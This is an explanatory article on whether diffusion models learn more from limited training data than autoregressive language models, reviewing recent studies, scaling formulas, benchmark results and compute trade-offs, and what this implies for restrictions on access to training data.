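# Data efficiency in diffusion models, and whether restricting training data slows AI progress

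## What is a diffusion model, and what does it mean to need less data?

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate new images, video or text resembling the examples in their training set. Engineers train such a network by corrupting the examples with noise and adjusting the network until it restores them well. To generate something new, they start from pure noise and have the network remove it step by step. Diffusion became the usual way to generate images after 2020, but nearly all large language models are still autoregressive, meaning they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

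Both kinds of model learn from enormous collections of human work, and the supply is limited. Some of it will run out, and some is behind barriers that its owners have put up against AI developers. Several recent papers claim that diffusion models can learn more from a small dataset than the other kind can. If so, restricting access to data might matter less than it seems to. But "needs less data" can mean several things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

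### Training on one image

A photograph is, to a computer, a long list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, use a simple recipe for training on it:

1. Draw an image ε of pure random noise, the same size as the photograph.
2. Draw a level t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε. At t = 1 the mixture is the clean photograph, and at t = 0 it is all noise.
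3. Feed z and t to the network, which outputs a prediction of the clean x.
4. Measure the squared error and nudge the network's parameters to reduce it.

Then repeat with the next photograph, or with the same one under new noise at a new level.

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.8, the noise value is −0.5 and t is 0.3. The mixture is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.11. If the network predicts 0.6, its squared error on that pixel is 0.04. Each new draw of the noise and t makes a different training example from the same photograph. When there is little noise, the network only has to remove grain. When there is a lot, the input barely shows a shape, and the network has to rely on what photographs generally look like to predict well.

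Early systems predicted the noise instead of the image, including the one in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), the paper that made the method popular. Either prediction can be calculated from the other. Given z, t and a prediction of x, the noise is ε = (z − t·x)/(1 − t). Li and He argue that the choice still matters in practice, because real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays while noise fills all of it, so a network of limited size can represent the image more easily than the noise. In their toy experiment, which embedded two-dimensional data in 512 dimensions, only the network that predicted clean data produced reasonable results.

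Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler starts at t = 0 with an image of pure noise, from which the network predicts the clean image. This first prediction is poor, roughly a blurred average of all the images the noise could have come from, so the sampler moves only a small part of the way towards it. The network then makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner image, and the process repeats. With 50 equal steps, the first step covers 1/50 of the distance to the current prediction, and the last step covers all that remains. Li and He take 50 steps by default, with a somewhat more accurate rule for each step, while Ho and colleagues took 1,000.

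To score the results, researchers mostly use FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. They pass a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones through Inception, an older image classifier, and record the classifier's internal features. They then compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each batch and compare them:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Identical statistics give zero, and lower is better. The choice of real images matters a good deal. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against test images kept out of training. They describe the comparison with the training images as standard practice, which is awkward for anyone studying small datasets, since a model that merely copied its training set would get an excellent score.

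### The same procedure on a sentence

There is nothing halfway between two words, so text diffusion needs another kind of noise. The most successful version hides tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained this way on 2.3 trillion tokens.

Take the sentence "Rain fell on the old roof" and count each word as one token. Training draws a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token independently with probability r. Suppose r comes out at 0.5 and the draw hides "fell", "old" and "roof". The network receives the other three words in their places and assigns probabilities to every word in its vocabulary for each gap. Say the correct words get 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The loss adds up their negative logarithms, 1.61 + 3.00 + 2.30 = 6.91, and divides by r, which gives 13.8. In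 general:

loss = average over r and over maskings of (1/r) × Σ −log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The division compensates for the varying number of hidden tokens (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*). On average, the draw hides 5.4 of the six words at a rate of 0.9 but only 0.6 at a rate of 0.1, so without the weight the heavily masked copies would dominate the average loss. The weight also makes the average loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the standard measure of how improbable the real text is under the model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a training loss without the weight improved faster at first but ended up worse. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), however,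 trains all its diffusion models without it.

To write a six-word sentence in three steps, the sampler starts with six gaps. The network fills all six, then the sampler keeps two words and hides the other four again. In the second step, the network predicts those four using the two kept words as context, and the sampler keeps two more. The third step fills in the last two. In theory, the sampler should choose at random which words to hide again, but LLaDA performed well when the sampler hid the words with the lowest predicted probability.

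An autoregressive model trains on a different set of prediction tasks from "Rain fell on the old roof". It predicts "fell" from "Rain", "on" from "Rain fell", and so on up to "roof" from "Rain fell on the old". Its loss is the unweighted sum of −log p(token | all earlier tokens), with no masking rate, and one pass through the network covers every position in the sentence. The tasks are the same each time the model trains on the sentence.

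Masking allows far more variety, with 2⁶ = 64 patterns for six words compared with six prefixes. Not all 64 are useful, and one hides nothing. Some patterns also reverse the reading order, for example by having the model predict "old" when "roof" is visible. But each pass provides less training signal, because on average only half of the tokens are hidden and the loss counts only those. It is therefore plausible that text diffusion learns slowly but keeps learning for longer on the same text.

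LLaDA's benchmark results are weak evidence about whether diffusion models need less data. It was broadly competitive with Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, but the two datasets differed in more than size, and a fair test has to hold the data fixed. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which describes a successor trained on 12 trillion tokens, places the original LLaDA behind strong autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5.

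### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Unique data are the distinct tokens or images available for training, each counted once no matter how often it is reused. An epoch is one full pass through them. A model trained on U unique tokens for E epochs processes D = U × E tokens in total, so one trained on 100 million unique tokens for 50 epochs processes 5 billion.

Validation loss is the prediction error on data kept out of training. During long training on a small dataset, it typically falls while the model learns patterns that hold generally, then rises as the model fits quirks of the training set. This rise, while training error keeps falling, is called overfitting. It is a sign that the model may be getting worse, but not proof. *Super Data Learners* (Ni et al.) reports models whose benchmark scores keep improving while their validation loss rises, because a multiple-choice score depends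 only on whether the model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones.

Data efficiency is how good a model becomes for a given amount of unique data. Compute efficiency is how good it becomes for a given number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A model can be more data-efficient than another but less compute-efficient. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares autoregressive and diffusion models trained on the same 100 million tokens of web text. After one pass through the data (one epoch), at the model size that prior scaling laws recommend, the autoregressive model had a validation loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65, where lower is better. When the data could be repeated, the best autoregressive model reached 3.71, at 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55, at 500. The autoregressive model is therefore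 the better choice here if computing power is scarce, and the diffusion model is better if text is scarce.

The size of the compute penalty depends on how one measures it. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual figure, that diffusion models need 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues re-examined the penalty using about 1,700 models. When they scored their diffusion model with the upper bound, as earlier work had, it needed 17.8 times the compute. When they used the exact likelihood of the text, taking tokens in the order the model would actually fill them in, the same model needed 12.8 times. A redesigned model that writes blocks of 32 tokens in sequence needed 7.8 times, and one with blocks of four tokens needed 3.0 times, but models that write in sequential blocks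 are already partly autoregressive. Wang and colleagues did not measure the benefit of repeating data, so their results don't show how much of the data advantage remains with short blocks.

### What the scaling law says about data

The standard formula relating loss to size and data comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and people in the field call it the Chinchilla law after the model in that paper:

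L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of many training runs. E, which here does not stand for epochs, is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a fixed amount of compute forces a choice between a larger model and more tokens. The paper recommends increasing both in about equal proportion. For a model with 10 billion parameters, it recommends about 205 billion tokens, which takes 1.23 × 10²² operations.

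If D cannot grow, the loss stays above E + B/D^b however large the network becomes. How much a shortage of data raises the loss depends on the exponent b. If b were 0.3, halving the tokens would raise the last term by about 23%, and cutting them to a tenth would double it. Having less data therefore raises the loss at every model size, but the last term grows much more slowly than the data shrink.

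The law assumes that every token is new, which makes comparisons between the two kinds of model misleading. In *Training Optimal*, Ni and colleagues fitted the same formula to text diffusion models and found that, in a single pass at equal compute, the best diffusion model uses two to five times as many tokens as the best autoregressive one. Diffusion models need less data only in the sense that they need fewer unique tokens, U, and only when the developer has enough compute to train on those tokens many times.

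### Three claims about needing less

Even when U is precisely defined, people confuse three claims: that a model needs less data, that it needs less human-made data, and that it needs less data from restricted sources. Evidence for one may not support another at all.

Needing less data is only about quantity, so it matters if restrictions work mainly by reducing the amount of data available. If a developer loses access to half of a corpus and a new method reaches the same loss with the other half, the only effect is that training takes more computation. But repeated training on the open half can't teach the model a fact that appears only in the closed half.

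A developer can use less human-made data while using more data overall. For example, it can have one model rewrite each document in several ways and train another on all the versions, or train an image model partly on generated images. This is most relevant to the worry that human writing will run out. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that the public supply may be exhausted by 2028. It is less directly relevant to restrictions on training data, because if the model that did the rewriting was trained on closed data, the new model still depends on that data indirectly.

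A developer can also avoid restricted sources without reducing the amount of training data, by replacing them with public-domain books, openly licensed code or text that it pays for. Here, an access restriction is any legal, technical or contractual barrier to training on data, such as an opt-out, crawler block, paywall or court order. Avoiding restricted data may make a model less capable, depending on how well accessible material can replace it. A better training objective does not remove this problem, because even a model that needs very few hospital scans may have no substitute for them.

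The question is whether restricting access to training data slows the growth of what AI systems can do. If developers can compensate with extra computation, synthetic data or open sources, a restriction raises their expenses and delays them temporarily. It has a lasting effect only if some of the lost ability can't be recovered, however much they spend on substitutes.

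## How much more can text diffusion models learn from the same text?

In 2025, two research groups trained text diffusion models and autoregressive models on the same limited text, repeating it many times. In both studies the autoregressive models led at first and then stopped improving, and the diffusion models overtook them. The best estimate so far is that a diffusion model needs about a third as much unique text as an autoregressive model, but many times more computation. Even the largest of these experiments was small compared with the training of a commercial language model.

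### Two hundred models on the same web text

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on samples of 25, 50 and 100 million tokens from C4, a public collection of English web pages. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, and the longest runs went through the text 800 times. Both kinds used the same network design and training settings. The settings came from earlier work on autoregressive models, so the team thought they might slightly favour those models.

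With 100 million training tokens, the best loss was 3.55 for diffusion, after 500 epochs, and 3.71 for autoregression, after 50. When a model has a loss of L, its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among e^L equally likely tokens. That is about 35 tokens for the diffusion model and 41 for the autoregressive one. The diffusion loss is an upper bound, so the true gap may be somewhat wider.

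The winning autoregressive model took 4.32 × 10¹⁸ operations to train and the winning diffusion model took 1.24 × 10²⁰, or 29 times as many. By the 6 × N × D rule, they had roughly 145 million and 415 million parameters, respectively. The extra epochs therefore account for a factor of ten and the larger model for a factor of nearly three.

The autoregressive models could not have benefited from the extra computation, because their validation loss rose when training went on much longer. The diffusion models showed no overfitting within the budget, but their loss after one epoch was 10.65, barely better than the 10.8 they would have scored by guessing at random among the vocabulary's 50,000 or so tokens.

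The advantage carried over to other kinds of text. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the best diffusion model had a loss of about 4.5 against 4.9. On TinyStories, a set of very simple stories, the two were almost level at 2.93 and 2.96.

The team also ran standard benchmarks, adding a larger diffusion model for these tests. It had 2.3 billion parameters, trained on 500 million tokens for 130 epochs, and was still improving when the team ran out of computing time. The table gives the rounded percentage of correct answers, starting with the benchmarks where diffusion had the largest lead at 500 million tokens.

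| Benchmark | Guessing | Autoregressive, 100M tokens | Diffusion, 100M tokens | Autoregressive, 500M tokens | Diffusion, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 25 | 58.1 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 79.1 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 22.3 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| RACE | 25 | 25.3 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
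| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.9 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

Diffusion won 15 of the 18 comparisons. It lost narrowly at both data sizes on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and by about two points at 500 million tokens on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Prabhudesai and colleagues' claim that diffusion "consistently" outperforms is a little too strong.

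Some of the wins are also weak evidence. With 100 million tokens, both models did worse than guessing on BoolQ and stayed close to chance on WinoGrande. Wang and colleagues left BoolQ, WinoGrande and COPA out of their own comparison because small models' scores on them were indistinguishable from chance or noise. Diffusion wins five of the six remaining benchmarks at each data size, with large leads on SciQ (science questions) and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage).

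The diffusion model trained on 100 million tokens did slightly better on SciQ, LAMBADA and RACE than the autoregressive model trained on 500 million, so it needed roughly a fifth of the text on those tasks. It was still clearly behind on ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA.

### What is a repeated pass worth?

To put a number on the value of repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had developed for autoregressive models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. It assumes that each pass through the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If the first pass counts as 1 and the fraction is δ, the second counts as 1 − δ, the third as (1 − δ)², and so on. Adding up E passes over U unique tokens gives, to a close approximation:

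D′ = U + U·R(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R)), where R = (1 − δ)/δ

D′, the effective data, is the number of fresh tokens that would have helped the model as much as the repeated ones did. It replaces D in the Chinchilla law, and a similar correction applies to the number of parameters. Researchers find R by fitting the formula to the losses of many training runs. D′ never exceeds U × (1 + R), however large E becomes.

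For 100 epochs with R = 15, the exponent is −99/15 = −6.6, the bracket is 0.999, and D′ comes to 16 × U. So 100 passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 16 times as much fresh text. The table shows the same calculation for the other fitted values.

| Fitted value of R | Loss of value per pass | Worth of 100 epochs | Most that repetition can ever give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (autoregressive, Muennighoff and colleagues) | 6.3% | 16 datasets | 16 datasets |
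| 31 (autoregressive, Prabhudesai and colleagues) | 3.1% | 31 datasets | 32 datasets |
| 494 (diffusion, Prabhudesai and colleagues) | 0.2% | 91 datasets | 495 datasets |

The values of R are less settled than this suggests. For diffusion, the paper gives about 500 in its summary, 512.85 in the main text and 493.89 in a table. For autoregressive models, it gives 31.93 and 31.19, and quotes an older estimate of 15. The discrepancy hardly matters for diffusion, because 100 epochs are worth about 91 datasets with any of the three values. For autoregressive models, using 31 instead of 15 roughly doubles the result.

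The paper also calls R a half-life, which is slightly inaccurate. The value of another pass over the data falls to half its original level after about 0.69 × R repeats, or about 340 repeats for diffusion and 22 for autoregression.

The formula is consistent with a simpler rule in the same paper, that an autoregressive model can train on the same text about four times, and a diffusion model about 100 times, before repeated text becomes noticeably worse than new text. For the autoregressive model (R = 15), four passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text. For the diffusion model (R = 494), 100 passes are worth 91, so both get a little over 90% of the value of the same amount of new text.

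The formula expresses repeated tokens in terms of fresh tokens for the same kind of model, and a diffusion model learns less from a fresh token than an autoregressive model does. The difference between 91 and 31 therefore doesn't show a threefold advantage for diffusion.

Ni and colleagues point out in *Training Optimal* that the formula also cannot represent overfitting, because D′ can only rise with more epochs, so the predicted loss can only fall. This is probably why the formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the diffusion losses but only 76% in the autoregressive ones. The autoregressive R is therefore less reliable than the diffusion R, which makes the size of the contrast between them less certain.

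### Larger models, better text and code

In *Super Data Learners*, Ni and colleagues ran experiments closer to practical scale. Their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each main run processed 96 billion tokens, so a model with 1 billion unique tokens went through them 96 times. They tracked scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They looked for the crossover, the point at which a diffusion model overtakes an autoregressive model of the same size trained on the same text.

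They first varied the amount of unique text from 0.5 to 96 billion tokens, using models with 1 billion parameters. The crossover came later as the text increased, and beyond about 1.5 billion unique tokens it didn't come before training ended. The claim of "more than a threefold" gain in data efficiency comes from this experiment. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens scored about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion, and the diffusion model was still improving while the autoregressive model had levelled off. The figure is rough because it comes from comparing benchmark curves at one model size.

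In the same runs, cutting the unique text from 96 billion tokens to 0.5 billion barely lowered the diffusion models' scores. This result is quoted less often but may be more informative, because it shows that at this training length, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters was limited much more by computation than by text.

The team also tested the effect of text quality by drawing 1 billion tokens from each of three quality grades of the same web corpus and training on each sample for 96 epochs. Better text helped both kinds of model but helped the autoregressive models more, so the crossover came slightly later.

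Increasing model size had the opposite effect and moved the crossover earlier. On 1 billion unique tokens, larger diffusion models did better than smaller ones, while larger autoregressive models did worse. Even the smallest diffusion model beat every autoregressive model. The team repeated the experiment with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For models with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them in use at a time, the crossover came later than for ordinary models with 8 billion parameters but earlier than for ordinary models with 1 billion.

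The two studies are hard to combine because their methods differ. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the best diffusion model with the best autoregressive model, whatever their size and training length. Ni and colleagues gave diffusion an easier test by comparing models of equal size at the same point in training, and they kept training the autoregressive models long after a sensible developer would have stopped.

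In their largest experiment, they trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters, one of each kind, on 10 billion unique tokens of computer code, nearly all Python. Training ran for about 150 epochs, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. They chose 10 billion because that is about how much good text exists for some programming languages.

On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the diffusion model took the lead early. On HumanEval, a similar set, the two models' scores met only near the end of training. The team suspects that the testing format caused the difference, since the models got three worked examples before each MBPP question and none for HumanEval. If so, when the crossover happens depends partly on how the models are prompted. The team also claims that the diffusion model matched leading autoregressive code models trained on trillions of unique tokens.

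In another run, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters trained on only 1 billion tokens, repeated 480 times. It scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for the autoregressive model, and it was still improving. The gain on HellaSwag is real, but MMLU offers four answers to each question, so 33% is only eight points above guessing and the model learned very little of what the test covers.

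### How long can the repetition go on?

Diffusion models do overfit eventually. Ni and colleagues trained a range of them for up to 1,000 epochs, and validation loss began to rise when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough. The rise started later with more text and earlier with more parameters.

In *Training Optimal*, the same group fitted a rule to 21,345 training runs. The number of epochs before the loss starts to rise is roughly proportional to U^0.39 / N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. Ten times as much unique text allows about 2.5 times as many epochs, while ten times as many parameters cuts the number to about 28% of its previous value. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion unique tokens, the rule gives about 1,100 epochs.

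The figure of 1,100 epochs is an extrapolation. Running that many would take almost 7 × 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the amount given by the Chinchilla law for a model of that size. Scaled down from the same figure, the rule also gives only about 170 epochs for the best diffusion model of Prabhudesai and colleagues, which had its lowest loss at 500. The rule is approximate and the two groups trained their models differently, but a threefold error at small scale is a reason not to rely on the figure of 1,100.

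### Do other groups find the same?

The basic pattern has held up in small independent tests. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens from a different web corpus. With the 2025 studies' training settings, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. But regularising both models more strongly, with a heavier penalty on large parameter values, removed most of this difference, which seriously challenges the whole comparison.

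In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each type on 50 million tokens from TinyStories for 20,000 steps, or between six and seven epochs. The autoregressive model learned faster but began to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. This confirms the shape of the curves, but the run was too short to show much about which model would eventually do better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also reports that autoregressive models overfit while diffusion models continue to improve.

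All of these tests are small. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the results on billions of unique tokens, so the evidence at that scale comes from one group, and the evidence at 10 billion tokens comes from a single pair of models.

### The price of the extra passes

Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as many training operations to reach its peak performance as an autoregressive model needs to reach its own. The diffusion model's peak is usually much higher. They base the estimate on preliminary experiments and add that the exact figure depends on the model and the amount of data. In the much smaller experiments of Prabhudesai and colleagues, the best diffusion model used 29 times as many training operations as the best autoregressive model, but the diffusion models had not yet peaked.

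Using the model also takes more computation. An autoregressive model stores its intermediate results for the tokens it has already written, so it processes each token once. A standard text diffusion model recalculates the entire text at every step. Ni and colleagues calculate that if it takes as many steps as there are tokens, it needs 16 times as many operations as an autoregressive model for a text of 16 tokens, and 4,700 times as many for one of 4,096. In practice it can take fewer steps, and chips can do much of the work in parallel, so the user waits far less than these ratios suggest, though the operator still has to pay for every operation performed.

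### The sixteenfold gap in a single pass

The sixteenfold penalty applies when every token is new. To measure it, Nie and colleagues set a series of budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. For each one, they trained models of several sizes and recorded the lowest loss. Smaller models got more tokens, so that every model at a given budget used the same number of operations. The corpus had 627 billion tokens, so no run had to repeat any. As the budget grew, the loss fell at about the same rate for both kinds of model, so the penalty stayed roughly constant.

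Nie and colleagues also found that the best diffusion model for a given compute budget has about half as many parameters as the best autoregressive model, and so trains on twice as many tokens. A diffusion model needs 16 times the compute to match an autoregressive model when each sees its text only once, and that much compute allows about four times as many parameters and tokens. The diffusion model therefore needs to be about twice as large and to train on about eight times as much text.

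Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue that the figure of 16 is out of date. They repeated the experiment with the same corpus and similar settings, but changed the scoring, the way the model generates text, and the network.

The first change was to the scoring. The usual upper bound on a diffusion model's loss equals its average loss over random writing orders, which real systems don't use. Scoring the same trained models in the order they would use reduced the compute multiple from 17.8 to 12.8. The fitted curves are consistent with this. At 10²⁰ operations, the diffusion model's loss is about 2.78, and the autoregressive curve reaches the same loss at just under 8 × 10¹⁸, roughly a thirteenth of the budget.

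Next, they had the model write in blocks, filling in the words within each block in any order. This helped even though each training step takes about twice as much compute.

Finally, they split the network into an encoder, which processes the text already written, and a decoder, which fills in the current block. This avoids most of the extra computation per step. The table gives the computation needed as a multiple of what an autoregressive model needs, all with the new scoring.

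| Length of block | One network | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 | – |
| 32 tokens | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 tokens | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 tokens | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 tokens | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The team then trained a few models at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, three times the largest budget in the fit, to test whether the curves held at larger budgets. For blocks of 32 tokens, the predicted difference in loss from the autoregressive model was 0.294, and the measured difference was 0.297. They used a single random seed throughout and didn't tune the training settings for each size, so the second digit of these multiples may not be reliable. Other hybrid designs show a similar pattern. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2026) reports better results than earlier diffusion models in far fewer training steps.

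Wang and colleagues ran no experiments with repeated data, so none of this shows that the data saving now takes less compute. A block of four tokens has only 16 possible masking patterns. If repetition is useful because the patterns vary, shorter blocks may reduce that benefit as well as the compute required.

The change in scoring is easier to apply to Prabhudesai and colleagues' results, because it doesn't alter the model. They scored their diffusion models with the upper bound on the loss. In Wang and colleagues' fits, exact scoring lowers the diffusion loss by about 0.05 at 10²⁰ operations. A similar correction would widen the gap of 0.16 at 100 million tokens and make the crossover come earlier, but no one has measured the correction on repeated text.

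### How much computing power before diffusion wins?

A developer with a fixed amount of text would want to know how much computation it takes before diffusion becomes the better choice. Prabhudesai and colleagues calculated this from their fitted loss curves. For each amount of unique text U, they found the budget C at which both kinds of model have the same loss, and the results fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

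log₁₀ U = 0.460 × log₁₀ C − 1.050

For 100 million tokens, log₁₀ U is 8, so log₁₀ C = (8 + 1.050)/0.460 = 19.67 and C is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The diffusion model is better than the autoregressive model only above that budget. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about 150-fold. For 10 trillion tokens, log₁₀ C = (13 + 1.050)/0.460 = 30.54, so C is about 3.5 × 10³⁰ operations.

The line also gives the amount of unique data below which diffusion is the better choice for a given amount of compute. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 40,000 times as large as the Chinchilla example of a 10-billion-parameter model, the formula gives log₁₀ U = 11.23, or about 170 billion unique tokens. The Chinchilla law recommends about 41 trillion tokens for a run of that size, more than 200 times as many.

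These large figures come from extending the fitted line, and Prabhudesai and colleagues don't claim them. They fitted the line to datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens, and 170 billion is 1,700 times the top of that range. Over such a distance, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the threshold. A line through the same point at 100 million tokens would put the threshold for 10 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10³¹ if its slope were 0.42, and about 5 × 10²⁹ if its slope were 0.50.

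The only real result available for comparison with the extrapolation suggests that the line is too pessimistic about diffusion. For 10 billion unique tokens, the line gives a threshold of about 10²⁴ operations. Ni and colleagues trained coding models on that many unique tokens with about 1.5 × 10²² operations each, some 70 times less, and the diffusion model had already overtaken the autoregressive one. Part of the disagreement must come from the different tests, since Ni and colleagues measured performance on programming exercises instead of validation loss and didn't stop the autoregressive model at its best point. Code may also behave differently from web text.

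If the line really is 70 times too high everywhere, diffusion would be the better choice for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations when there are fewer than about 1.2 trillion unique tokens. With 10 trillion, diffusion would still need about 5 × 10²⁸ operations to be the better choice. A developer with most of the public web available would do better with an autoregressive model whether or not the line is too high.

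The case for diffusion is much stronger with small, specialised collections. Ni and colleagues mention robot logs, clinical records and languages with little written material, where only half a billion tokens may exist. For a collection of that size, the threshold on the line is about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, around an eighth of the optimal training compute for a 10-billion-parameter model under the Chinchilla law.

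## Can ordinary language models match that saving?

Ordinary autoregressive language models have largely matched diffusion's data saving in the small experiments that researchers have run so far. With standard settings, an autoregressive model soon stops learning from a small dataset and then gets worse. But those settings come from models trained on most of their text only once, and researchers who changed them have reported data savings as large as diffusion's. In one study the adjusted autoregressive model beat diffusion, while others found that it fell short. The disagreement matters to developers with little text because it affects whether a diffusion model is worth the trouble.

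### Three possible reasons for the advantage

Ni and colleagues think three things combine to help diffusion models. The models learn to predict a word from any of the other words, which may suit source code, databases and biological sequences, whose structure doesn't run entirely from left to right. Diffusion also uses more computation. Finally, random masking augments the data by turning each passage into many slightly different exercises, much as image researchers crop and flip photographs to get more out of a small collection.

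Computation is the least convincing of these explanations. By the 6 × N × D rule, two models of the same size that make the same number of passes use about the same training computation, and the autoregressive models still fell behind under those conditions. Diffusion models keep learning from extra passes, but that is what needs explaining. Ni and colleagues have some evidence that computation per token matters. Among autoregressive models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 billion unique tokens, the one that used all its parameters on every token beat the mixture-of-experts model, which used an eighth of them. But an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters beat both.

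The effects of order and augmentation are hard to separate, because each new masking of a sentence creates a new training example and also changes the order in which the model predicts the words. Ni and colleagues decided they couldn't train an autoregressive model on many orders while holding everything else fixed, so they tested only the effect of noise. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested both order and noise.

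### Sixteen orders for the same text

Researchers trained autoregressive models with 278 million parameters for 100 epochs, using between one and 16 token orders. Each time a passage came up, the program picked one of the orders at random and had the model predict the tokens one by one in that order. The normal order was always included, and all the tests used it. With more orders, the validation loss was lower and overfitting started later. With 16, the loss came close to that of diffusion models.

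These orders were much less shuffled than diffusion's, so we can't conclude from them that reading in any order makes diffusion data-efficient. To make each one, the program added random noise to the position numbers and sorted the results. For example, if the noise on positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 is +1.5, −0.3, +0.6 and −2.0, the sums are 2.5, 1.7, 3.6 and 2.0, and the new order is 2, 4, 1, 3. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the first shuffled order, 2 for the next, and so on up to 15. The passages were 2,048 tokens long, so even the most shuffled version still ran broadly from left to right, with the words scrambled locally.

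Shuffling also hides context. In the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the model has to predict token 4 from token 2 alone, which is much like filling a gap in a masked sentence. And since the model had no information about which position came next, it had to spread its probability over several nearby tokens. The experiment is good evidence that varying the prediction task helps an autoregressive model, but weaker evidence that the order itself is what matters.

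Prabhudesai and colleagues tested two kinds of noise, and neither lowered the validation loss or stopped the models from overfitting. The first was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They dropped 25, 50 or 75% of the connections in attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. In other runs, they masked some input tokens by blocking all attention to them. However, these models had 140 million parameters and trained for 50 epochs, while the diffusion model they had to match was about three times as large and had trained for 500.

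### Conflicting results on noise

Ni and colleagues had more success with noise. They trained autoregressive models with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs, hiding between 10 and 90% of the input tokens. Light masking helped substantially, but heavy masking ruined the model. In separate runs, they applied dropout to the outputs of the network's neurons, also at rates from 10 to 90%, which helped too. But even with the best masking rate, 10%, the model fell well short of the diffusion model. It had also stopped improving by the end of training, while the diffusion model was still improving.

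*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* reports the opposite. Its models had 0.6 billion parameters and trained on 3 billion unique tokens for 120 epochs. The most informative run trained a hybrid, an ordinary autoregressive model with diffusion's masking added, using a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each passage. The hybrid predicted tokens only from left to right, yet its results were nearly identical to those of the full diffusion model. This suggests that diffusion's advantage doesn't come from predicting tokens in any order.

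Simpler changes did even better. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across six benchmarks, with LAMBADA listed separately. MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, process each token separately.

| Training method | All six | LAMBADA | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, standard settings | 46.83 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| Autoregressive, diffusion-style masking | 47.98 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
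| Diffusion | 48.08 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95 | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in MLP layers | 51.30 | 56.6 | 50.2 |

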